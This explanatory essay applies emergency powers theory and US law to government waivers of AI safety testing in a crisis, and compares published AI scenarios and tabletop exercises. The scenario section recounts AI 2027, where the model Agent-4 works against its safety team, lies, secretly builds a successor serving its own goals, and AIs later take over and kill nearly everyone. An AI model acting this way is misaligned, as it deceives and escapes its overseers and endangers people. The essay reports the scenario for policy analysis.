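# Emergency powers theory and the waiving of AI safety checks in a crisis

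## Emergency powers, AI release gates and what a waiver is

Emergency powers theory is the branch of constitutional and political thought that studies what happens to legal limits on government in a crisis. Some of its main writers expect the executive (in the United States, the president and the agencies under him) to set the limits aside at once, while others expect courts and statutes to slow the executive down. Other work covers the aftermath, when a government keeps powers it took up for the crisis.

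Most of the cases behind these theories are wars, strikes and terrorist attacks, but AI has begun to provide another. Since 2023 the US government has asked developers of the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, to share test results or give officials early access, and some legislators want to make testing before release compulsory. In a serious enough crisis, a government may want a model before testing is finished. Whether the testing requirement would still be enforced depends a good deal on who imposed it and who can waive it.

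### Emergency powers in US law

An emergency power is authority that a government may use only when it declares or faces a crisis, or may use more freely then. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says these powers are meant to temporarily increase executive power when events move too fast for Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, some federal emergency powers are available to the president all the time, with little or no qualification, while others are written into statutes but unavailable until he formally declares a national emergency. The Brennan Center has counted 137 statutory powers that a presidential declaration may make available, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress.

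Presidents of both parties use emergency powers for purposes other than responding to sudden disasters. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* gives two examples: Donald Trump's 2019 declaration at the southern border, which he used to build a wall that Congress had refused to fund, and Joe Biden's attempt to forgive hundreds of billions of dollars in student loans by citing the COVID-19 pandemic.

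People have long disagreed about whether a president also has emergency powers that no statute grants. Bunk's *The Making of Emergencies* recounts the dispute between Theodore Roosevelt and his successor, William Howard Taft. Roosevelt held that a president had a duty to do anything the nation needed unless the Constitution or the laws forbade it. Taft denied that this "undefined residuum of power" existed. Congress has legislated so little on AI models that much of what a president might want to do with one in a crisis would be neither authorized nor forbidden, and these are the actions on which Roosevelt and Taft disagreed.

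Four US instruments matter most for AI:

- The National Emergencies Act of 1976 obliges the president to declare an emergency formally and to name the statutory powers he is using. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president, once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad, block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest.
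- The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, subsidize production and demand information from industry, all for the sake of "national defense".
- Export controls require a license from the Commerce Department before listed goods, software or know-how go abroad or to certain foreign buyers. They are everyday regulation and need no emergency.

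Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act so that it could end an emergency by its own vote, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling in effect removed that power. According to Bunk, presidents have since kept emergencies going for years by signing renewals, and Congress has not held the six-monthly reviews that the act calls for.

Congress did not write any of the four with lifting a safety test in mind. IEEPA and export controls mostly stop things from moving, and the Defense Production Act mostly makes companies produce things. The Defense Production Act has the widest reach at home because its definition of national defense covers protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) traces that phrase to the period after the September 11 attacks, when Congress was worried about terrorism against power grids and other networks. The act would therefore apply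 to an attack on the grid. But the authority to move an order for a product ahead of others does not obviously include the authority to cancel a test of that product, and a president who relied on the act for that would be making a new argument.

### Gates, waivers and friction

A release gate is a requirement that someone test, review or approve an AI model before it is released or put to a given use. A waiver is a decision, in any legal form, that lets a model be released or used that way without meeting the requirement.

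The last part of that definition makes it broad. A president might sign a formal exemption, or an agency might cut a month of testing to two days and call the result complete. Government lawyers might interpret the rule so that it no longer covers the model, or officials might decline to enforce it. All of these are waivers, so a count of signed exemptions alone would miss the other three kinds.

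A waiver removes an obstacle for a developer that is willing to supply a user, but it does not require any developer to do so. A president needs some further authority to compel a developer that refuses.

Legal friction occurs when courts, legislatures, statutes or other governments delay, narrow or reverse an executive measure. Biden's student loan plan met a lot of it, as the Supreme Court struck the plan down in 2023 before the government had cancelled any debt under it. Public anger or a developer's refusal may also stop a waiver, but it counts as legal friction only if it works through one of these channels. The distinction matters because, according to one of the theories, politics restrains presidents far more than law does.

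### Who can lift which gate

A release gate can come from a national statute, an executive order, a state or foreign law, or a company's own policy. In the United States in late 2026, most existing gates are of the less binding kinds.

**National statute.** Congress can amend or repeal a statute, but a president cannot change one by order. An official can waive a statute only as far as the statute itself allows. In a minor example from September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter advised companies in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order altered no statute, since only Congress could change the legal definition.

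No federal statute imposes a general release gate on frontier models, and existing powers probably cannot substitute for one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed eleven sets of these powers and concluded that a full licensing regime would need new legislation. The clearest draft of a statutory gate is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled in autumn 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to put any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations through a Department of Energy testing program before deployment, or face steep daily fines. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved.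 This would close one route to a quiet waiver, in which the Secretary exempts a model by changing the definition.

In November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still listed federal safety rules for frontier models among the proposals awaiting the next Congress (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The most prominent, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This emergency power would add a restriction rather than waive one. The bill is not close to passage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

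**Executive order.** A president can revoke an executive order, his own or a predecessor's, by signing another, without anyone's consent. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results to the Commerce Department. Lawyers disagreed over whether the act authorized this. The Institute for Law & AI found the main public objections "legally dubious", whereas Mehra argued that the order exceeded the statute. No court had to decide, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

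The current example is the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026). It provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The framework is voluntary, so it is a gate only for developers that opt in, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so an outsider could not use it to sue for the 30 days to be observed. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

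**State or foreign law.** The president cannot lift these requirements on his own. A state legislature can amend its law, a court can strike it down, and Congress can preempt it by passing a federal law that displaces it. California's frontier safety law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law is binding, but it is a weak gate because its requirements are closer to disclosure than to a test that a model could fail.

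The federal government has repeatedly tried to preempt such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, but by June 2026 the administration's push had stalled in the courts (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A newer House proposal would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the proposal's Republican author describing "a frustratingly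 slow process". Given this record, preemption within days is unlikely.

The president has even less power over foreign law, but that law usually governs release in the foreign market, so it would rarely stop an American developer from supplying an AI system to an American utility.

**Company policy.** Managers can waive a rule they wrote themselves unless they have given a board or an auditor a veto over it. The closest thing to a common standard is the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists its four commitments: internal controls on models, a team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Most of this was not yet in place in early December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the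 agreed dates as December 31 for hiring the auditor and January 31, 2027 for minimum internal standards.

None of those four commitments requires an outsider's approval before a release. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), noted that the largest developers can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the commission is a federal agency and seems unlikely to pursue a company for doing what the president asked. A company's gate is therefore the easiest to lift when the company agrees. If it refuses, the president cannot amend its private policy and has to bargain, threaten or find a power to compel it.

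### A hypothetical 72-hour case

In a hypothetical case, a federal statute requires a 30-day government evaluation before any frontier model with strong cyber capabilities leaves its developer. On day 4 of one such evaluation, a foreign state attacks the US power grid. The model can find and patch software flaws faster than anything the grid's defenders have, and the president wants them to have it within 72 hours. That deadline falls on day 7, with 23 days of evaluation left. The developer is willing to provide the model, but nobody yet knows whether it is safe to use inside a utility's control systems.

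The 30-day window comes from the June 2026 White House order. It falls before release to trusted partners, so the people protecting critical infrastructure don't get the model until after it ends. The same order directs officials to help local utilities obtain such models. A government can sincerely want both to test a model and to get it to defenders early, but the attack forces it to choose.

Faster testing is hard to count on as a way to avoid the choice. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the existing federal testing center, part of the Commerce Department, had $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Declaring a 30-day evaluation finished on day 7 is also a waiver.

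How the president can set the gate aside depends on its legal source. If it rests on an executive order, he can sign a new one within the hour. If it rests on the developer's own policy, he can ask the chief executive to waive it. If it rests on a state law, he would have to argue that federal authority overrides that law, and he would need the developer's lawyers to agree.

The case also favors a waiver, because the attack is real, it comes from abroad, and the release is to a limited group of defenders. It would therefore be bold for a theory to predict serious friction even here. If the theory instead predicts a fast waiver, we learn much less from it about less clear-cut crises, such as a fear that a rival country is about to pull ahead in AI.

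### Four measures for comparing the theories

Speed is the time from the attack to the decision that lets the model through. The 72-hour mark gives a clear pass or fail, but it also matters whether the decision comes in hour 2 or hour 70. A president who spends three days consulting lawyers is somewhat constrained by law, even if he gets his way.

The legal form of a waiver is how it is carried out. The president might use an exemption written into the statute, issue an order based on another statute, adopt a strained reading of the law, or break the law openly and defend doing so afterwards. The form affects later court review, because a signed order gives a judge something to examine, while a quiet decision not to enforce the law may leave very little.

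Resistance depends on who objects and whether they can stop the waiver in time. The evaluators, members of Congress, a state attorney general or a rival company might all object. They would have to stop the waiver before the defenders have the model, because copies spread across dozens of utilities would be hard to recall. A court ruling in week three would be legal friction and might shape the next crisis, but it would come too late for this one. A president can get the model by day 7 and still lose the lawsuit, so a fast waiver and legal friction can both occur in the same crisis.

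Duration is how long the waiver lasts after the reason for it ends. It might cover only this one model until the grid is back up. It might run for as long as the president keeps renewing the emergency, which under current law can be years. Or the 30-day evaluation might remain officially required while officials treat it as optional for every later model, and no one would have to announce the change.

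## How published AI scenarios show safety gates being waived

The 72-hour case is hypothetical, and the United States has no statutory safety gate to test it on. The nearest substitutes are scenarios, in which forecasters narrate an AI crisis step by step, and tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts act one out. A scenario is evidence only of what its authors expect governments to do. It is still worth reading closely because its authors have to choose who makes the decision, on what authority, and who objects.

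### The committee vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems come to outperform people at almost everything. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind.

By autumn 2027 in the story, two weak gates have failed. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute never sees the models that OpenBrain uses in-house. In July, OpenBrain gives a cheaper model to outside evaluators one week before releasing it to the public. Their early results suggest that it could help amateurs design a bioweapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway, though the model is hard to misuse as long as it stays on the company's servers. Rival companies call for immediate regulation, but OpenBrain already has the president's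 support.

The main decision concerns Agent-4, a model that by September runs much of OpenBrain's research. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against them and asks managers to stop using it until the team can test it further. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House amends an existing Pentagon contract to create an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

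The story then splits into a race ending, where the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and a slowdown ending, where it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The contract, the evidence and the law are the same in both, so two members changing sides would account for the difference.

Strictly speaking, neither vote waives a safety check, because no rule required Agent-4 to pass a test before OpenBrain used it. The model also stays in use while people argue about it, so delay in Congress or the courts favors the company. A 30-day federal evaluation would reverse this, because the model would stay locked up unless someone in government took a legal step to release it. The 6–4 vote is therefore weaker evidence about waivers than it first appears, even as a guide to what the authors expect.

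In the race ending, no one restores the check. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and in November the company starts using a successor that Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve Agent-4's own ends. By 2028 the humans nominally in charge almost always accept the successor's recommendations, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. Before then, the government also creates special economic zones for robot factories and lifts the usual red tape inside them. This is the plainest waiver in the story, and Kokotajlo and colleagues name no statute that would allow it.

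### The Defense Production Act in the slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and it shuts the model down once researchers catch it lying. The company loses its lead over DeepCent because of the delay. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the most advanced projects of five trailing US companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

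The president here is making up for time lost to a safety decision, not lifting a safety test. But the legal step is far more aggressive than putting a government order ahead of other customers' orders, as Kokotajlo and colleagues recognize. In a marginal note, they explain that the takeover is politically and legally possible because the companies' leaders file no lawsuits and accept token payments in return for joining the leadership of the merged project. In an earlier note, they predict a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted.

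This is the most useful detail in the scenario for comparing theories of emergency power. Courts play almost no part in the story, yet the scenario predicts serious legal obstacles as soon as a wealthy company refuses to cooperate. In the 72-hour case the developer is willing, so by the same reasoning the president should face few.

The restored caution lasts about six months. By April 2028 OpenBrain is building a superintelligent model, and the AIs themselves have written most of the argument for its safety. Some people beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind.

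The Oversight Committee also outlasts the emergency that produced it. By then it includes the president and controls the most powerful AI systems in the country. According to an appendix, the committee must eventually either hand that control to democratic institutions or use it to subvert them, and both outcomes are plausible.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, published an earlier forecast, *Situational Awareness*, in 2024. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of national project to build superintelligence. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems, or the discovery that China has infiltrated the leading labs. The labs then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), probably through defense contracts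 or a joint venture, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars.

Aschenbrenner's model for how fast the government could act is March 2020, when the country shut down over COVID-19 and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. His other precedent, the atomic bomb, was much slower. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about it in 1939, but the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government will be late and clumsy again. The pandemic is the better guide to a sudden attack on the grid, while the bomb seems closer to a slowly growing fear of a rival's progress.

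He comes closest to describing a release gate when he imagines officials facing ambiguous safety measurements. They could delay the next training run by three months to learn more, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He argues that the choice needs a serious chain of command, and that managing such a year will be more like fighting a war than like putting safety standards through a bureaucracy, but he does not say what the officials should do.

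*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario in which a company waives its own safety gate, with no president, order or emergency declaration involved. The developer's evaluations show that a new model has dangerous capabilities, and the developer is unsure whether its safeguards are sufficient. It uses the model for AI research anyway because it fears that a less cautious competitor will get there first. Congress has passed no major AI legislation, and worried employees do not know whom in government to contact.

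### RAND's exercises

One advantage of a tabletop exercise over a story is that the players choose what happens. RAND, a policy research organization, has run the largest series of these exercises on advanced AI. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine crisis scenarios. He describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise format. Players face an acute crisis that is also a step towards much more powerful AI, and someone acting as the national security adviser leads the discussion. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players formed a simulated Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. They went through the crisis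 in four separate sessions and had to recommend a government response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a European counterpart to the series, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

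The format limits what these exercises can show about waivers. A Principals Committee includes no senators or judges, and it only advises. Two hours of play can show which options senior people choose under pressure, but it is a poor way to learn whether a court would intervene three weeks later or whether a suspended test would ever be reinstated. The choice of crisis also matters, because the obvious response to an AI-generated virus or a robot insurgency is to restrict models, while in the 72-hour case the president wants a model released because it is the remedy.

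### The scenarios compared

The table applies the four measures to each main decision. For the RAND exercise, the entries describe the format, not the players' choices.

| Scenario and decision | Trigger | Who decides | Legal basis | Time taken | Congress and courts | Does the check return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending: keep using Agent-4 | Leaked safety memo; China two months behind | Company–government committee, 6–4 | Amended Pentagon contract | Weeks | Subpoenas; no court case | No |
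| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending: restrict Agent-4 | Same memo; public pressure | Same committee, 6–4 | Same contract | Weeks | Subpoenas; no court case | Yes, for about six months |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending: merge rivals' computing power | Lost lead over China | President | Defense Production Act, with the companies' consent | Three months from plan to use | No lawsuits | No test lifted; merger not reversed |
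| Situational Awareness: national project | Frightening demonstration or Chinese espionage | Executive, with merged labs | Contracts and appropriations | Weeks, if like COVID-19 | Congress pays | Left open |
| Wasil and colleagues: use a risky model in-house | Fear of a competitor | Developer | None needed | Not given | Congress has not acted | No |
| Smith and colleagues: respond to a robot insurgency | AI crisis | Simulated advisers to the president | Recommendation only | Two hours of play | No seat on the committee | Hard to show in two hours |

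None of the written scenarios includes a federal statute that forbids using a model until it passes a test, so none shows how a president would get around one. None of them times a decision precisely enough to compare it with the 72-hour mark either. The figure of "weeks" in the first two rows is based on a safety memo in September and a vote in October.

### What the authors assume about government

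Kokotajlo and colleagues write as if politics restrains the executive and law hardly does, which is close to Posner and Vermeule's position. Public pressure helps produce the vote to slow down, and employee protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but no judge blocks anything. The story has little in common with Carl Schmitt's theory, because officials amend a contract and strike a bargain, and nobody declares an exception or suspends the law.

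AI 2027 explains in a single marginal note why Congress and the courts cannot stop OpenBrain, saying they are "too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop". The note cites no case or statute. The claim that they are out of the loop has the most support within the story, since Congress knows nothing of Agent-4 until the leak and sends its subpoenas soon afterwards. The claim that they are too slow is easier to test against real cases, but the scenario does not attempt this. When an opposition candidate in the 2028 campaign wants Congress to control the AIs, the vice president likewise replies that Congress would be much too slow.

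Aschenbrenner has more faith in the constitutional order. In Situational Awareness he expects it to adapt to the emergency and survive, with Congress as a willing partner. He argues that courts, laws and habits such as generals refusing illegal orders have checked government power for a very long time, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. That is a reason to prefer a government project to a private one, but it does not show that anyone would enforce a three-month safety delay against the government. He also notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials to prevent a repeat.

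Wasil and colleagues assume that Congress will not have legislated in time. They claim only that their scenarios are plausible illustrations. RAND's American exercises set the decision among the president's advisers, a reasonable choice for training people who may later hold those jobs.

Agreement between these works is weak evidence. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner worked at the same company, and the later scenario links to the earlier essays. Both describe an executive that takes charge through contracts while the labs go along, probably because they share assumptions.

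### Criticism and replies

Kokotajlo and colleagues make different claims for the two endings of *AI 2027*. The scenario's website states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that wargames and expert feedback informed it. But they wrote the race ending first, as what seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending later, looking for the most likely route from the same starting point to a future in which humans stay in control. The race ending is therefore the better guide to what they expect, though they recommend neither ending.

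In July 2026, the group recommended delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency from the labs and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Axios also reports that Vice President JD Vance read the original scenario, so at least one person who might advise on a real waiver has read a version in which a committee makes the decision under a contract.

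One reader objected that an AI as capable as Agent-4 could have talked the committee out of voting to slow down. One of the scenario's authors called this a good objection, but answered that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at corporate politics, and that the committee might act before Agent-4 learned of the decision. He also conceded that the objection may count against the slowdown ending. If so, the authors' case that a safety check could survive the crisis is even weaker.

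In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds a contradiction in the earlier essay. Aschenbrenner says he would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in industry, but three pages later he calls for what Dubach describes as the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. The essay partly answers this objection. Aschenbrenner writes that he changed his mind about AI after joining a lab, and that he expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to literal nationalization. But he also expects the result to be a project of the national security state in all but name, so the difference may matter little to a safety team that wants to say no.

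AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since revised its most important political premise. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies, not one, were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In the new story, two rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month. This makes the legal side of the slowdown ending harder to believe. A committee inside one company could not slow the other two, and a president who wanted to merge the companies under the Defense Production Act would need the consent of executives who each had a real chance of winning.

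## Schmitt's theory that the sovereign decides when rules stop applying

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German constitutional lawyer, thought that openly suspending a law shows who really governs. His view, called decisionism, is that a legal order rests on its rules and on someone's decision about when they apply. It gives a clear reason to expect a government to set a safety test aside at once in a crisis, but almost nobody in the published AI scenarios openly suspends a law.

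According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933, defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Academic rivals pushed him out of his position of power in 1936, and he remained unrepentant after the war. Scholars still dispute whether his earlier theory led him to Nazism or whether he was mainly an opportunist, but neither answer settles whether he was right about how governments behave in a crisis.

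### The argument of *Political Theology*

Schmitt begins his argument in the first chapter of *Political Theology* (1922) by claiming that every general rule depends on a normal situation. A rule requiring a 30-day evaluation, for example, depends on the assumption that nobody will suffer much if a model arrives a month late, and in the 72-hour case that assumption fails on day 4.

Schmitt argued that legislators cannot describe in advance every emergency or the measures it will require. They might write an exemption for war and then face an attack that nobody can yet trace to a state. He concluded that a constitution can at most name the person who may act.

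Someone therefore has to decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. Schmitt calls whoever makes these decisions the sovereign, and his book opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The sovereign also decides when normal life has returned and the ordinary rules apply again.

Later writers call Schmitt's "exception" the state of exception, in which a government suspends ordinary law in the name of preserving the state. Schmitt distinguished it from anarchy because the state survives and keeps order by means other than law. Schwab, who translated the book into English, describes a sovereign who slumbers in normal times and wakes when normality is under threat. A long run of presidents who obeyed the law would therefore not refute the theory.

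Schmitt wrote that a police measure or an emergency decree is not necessarily a true exception, because an exception involves unlimited authority and the suspension of the whole existing order. Waiving one evaluation falls far short of that. But he also followed the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who treated the power to suspend valid law, even in a single case, as the mark of sovereignty, and a waiver would meet that test.

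### Article 48 and the two kinds of dictator

Schmitt's working example was Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution. If public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the "necessary measures" to restore them, using armed force if needed. To do so, he could temporarily suspend seven listed basic rights. The Reichstag, or parliament, could demand an end to the measures at any time.

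Most German constitutional lawyers read the list as a limit on the whole power, so the president could override only those seven articles. Schmitt disagreed. By Schwab's account, he showed that different committees had drafted the two sentences, and argued that the list limited only which rights the president could suspend, leaving him free to take any other measure he thought necessary. A similar dispute could easily arise over an AI testing law whose emergency clause allowed "necessary measures" and then gave a few examples.

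In *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances*, Ferejohn and Hills credit Article 48 with some success in the early 1920s, when governments used it to put down insurrections and end hyperinflation. In 1932, Schmitt wanted President Hindenburg to use his powers to save the republic from parties that meant to destroy it, including the Nazis and Communists. In February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that helped Hitler consolidate power. The decree suspended exactly the seven rights listed in Article 48, so the stricter reading, which limited the president to suspending those rights, would not have prevented it.

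In *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt distinguished two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator suspends the law to restore the existing constitution. His model was the Roman dictator, who held delegated power for a limited time. A sovereign dictator uses a crisis to replace the constitution and claims to act for the people, as the governments of the French Revolution did. Schmitt considered the German president a commissarial dictator because Article 48 let him suspend the constitution but not abolish it.

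A president who waived the evaluation of one model and restored the rule once the grid was running would resemble the commissarial dictator. One who used the attack to abolish mandatory testing would be closer to the sovereign dictator, though on a tiny scale. Schmitt's theory identifies who makes that choice but is little help in predicting it.

### Agamben and the permanent exception

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that the exception has become a normal way of governing. Loevy, in *An Introduction to the Theory of Crisis Containment*, summarizes his view that law confines some people in zones that are inside the legal order yet expelled from it. *From Executive to Administration* (2008), a blog post on Schmitt and Vermeule, describes how Agamben turns a theory of sovereignty into a general claim about the modern state's power over life and death, with the camp as his main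 example.

Agamben's point about how long emergencies last also applies to software testing, though testing is very different from detention camps. In September 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze the property of foreigners who supported terrorism. Presidents have renewed the emergency every year for nearly 25 years (Donohue 2026, *The National Security Administrative State*).

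Even so, courts have continued to apply law within that emergency. In 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of the charity KindHearts. A federal court found in 2009 that the Treasury had acted arbitrarily and violated the charity's constitutional rights, and in 2012 the government took the charity off its list. An emergency can therefore become permanent without becoming lawless, so Agamben's claim is too strong. But KindHearts waited three years for a ruling, which suggests that such law would matter little within 72 hours.

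### Black holes and grey holes

Schmitt wrote about whole constitutions. Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, applied his ideas to the everyday law of US agencies, which would probably govern a waiver of AI safety checks. The main statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, sets out how agencies make rules, usually by publishing a proposal and taking public comments. It also lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority.

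Vermeule argues that this law contains "black holes", where no legal constraint applies to the executive, and "grey holes", where constraint exists in form only. He took the terms from critics of such gaps. *Legal Holes* (2009) traces them to the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus and to Johan Steyn, a British judge who had called Guantánamo Bay a legal black hole. Vermeule thinks the holes are inevitable. Criddle's *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* (2010) reports that Vermeule dismisses the idea of extending the rule of law to all administrative action as a "hopeless fantasy".

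Two exemptions in the act illustrate the difference:

- The **military-function exemption** lifts the rulemaking requirements "to the extent that there is involved" a military or foreign affairs function. Inside it, an agency owes the public no notice and no chance to comment, so it is a candidate for a black hole.
- The **good-cause exemption** lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". A court can review that finding, but the words are loose enough for a nervous judge to approve almost anything. Vermeule therefore counts it as a grey hole.

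Both exemptions excuse an agency from public procedure but not from the statute it administers, so neither cancels a safety test. If Congress left the length of the evaluation to the agency, officials could cite good cause and cut it to three days without asking for comments. If Congress wrote 30 days into the statute, officials would need some other authority to shorten the evaluation, or a court willing to rule that three days met the requirement.

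The evidence is mixed on whether courts treat these exemptions as holes in the law. Donohue finds hundreds of national-security cases that involve the act, including several in which judges read the military exemptions narrowly. In 1995 a federal appeals court refused to apply the military-function exemption to contractors who guarded a nuclear weapons site. The court observed that, on the government's reading, even the window washers would be performing a military function. But in 2003 another court readily applied the exemption to a security zone beside a Navy bombing range. An AI model meant for civilian utilities looks more like the first case, unless the military runs the grid's defense.

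On good cause, a writer at Law & Liberty looked quickly at a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and found a pattern that didn't fit a "Schmittian" emergency state. He declined to call this research, so it is only weak evidence against Vermeule.

The closest precedent for a waived safety test is a rule that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued before the 1991 Gulf War, which let the Pentagon give troops unapproved, investigational drugs without their consent. A service member sued, and the government invoked the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for military authority exercised in the field in time of war. The appeals court ruled after the war had ended. It rejected the government's argument because the dispute was about powers that Congress had given a civilian agency, not orders in battle, but it still upheld the rule.

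In 1997, Congress banned the practice unless the president himself signed a waiver. The next year, the Pentagon began a compulsory anthrax vaccination program without a waiver. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2003), a federal district court again refused to apply the exemption for military authority in the field and ruled for the service members. The judges did not treat the area as outside the law, but that ruling came about five years after the program began.

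The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own actions, a further gap that may matter more than either exemption. Courts can still review whether he has violated the Constitution, but not whether he abused his discretion under the act. Lower courts apply this protection only when the president has final responsibility for the last step of a decision. A testing law that let the president waive its requirements would therefore leave judges less to review than one that gave that power to the Secretary of Energy.

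### What the theory predicts for the 72-hour case

Schmitt's theory predicts a waiver within hours, because the president has already seen that the situation is abnormal and the law can't help him decide what to do. He might ask lawyers how to word the order, but he would not wait for their permission. If he waited until day 7 because they could find no legal authority for it, that would be evidence against Schmitt's theory, even if the model reached the utilities in time.

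Schmitt's sovereign would openly declare that the rule does not apply, whereas Vermeule's account suggests a signed document that cites a statute and states a finding of urgency in terms a deferential judge could accept. The signed document is much more plausible in the United States, whose constitution, as Ferejohn and Hills note, has no explicit emergency provision like Article 48.

Both versions of the theory predict that objections will not stop the release. Evaluators and members of Congress may protest, but judges would defer or rule too late. If a court blocked the release before day 7 and the president obeyed, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Vermeule's argument clearly covers this case, because he limited it to emergencies that involve national security and set aside economic crises and natural disasters.

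Schmitt's weakest prediction is about how long the waiver would last. The president decides when normal conditions have returned, so it could last two weeks or ten years. Agamben's version makes the more definite prediction that officials would keep treating the evaluation as optional after the emergency ended.

### Who is sovereign when a company holds the model

On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Schmitt's sovereign is the person or institution that can in fact suspend the law and use force to restore normality, whether or not the constitution recognizes that power. The sovereign also needs the backing of a large enough part of society. A company that refuses to hand over its model can frustrate the president without suspending any law, so refusal alone does not make it sovereign. If the president seized the model, and the army, the courts and the public accepted this,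 he would meet Schmitt's test.

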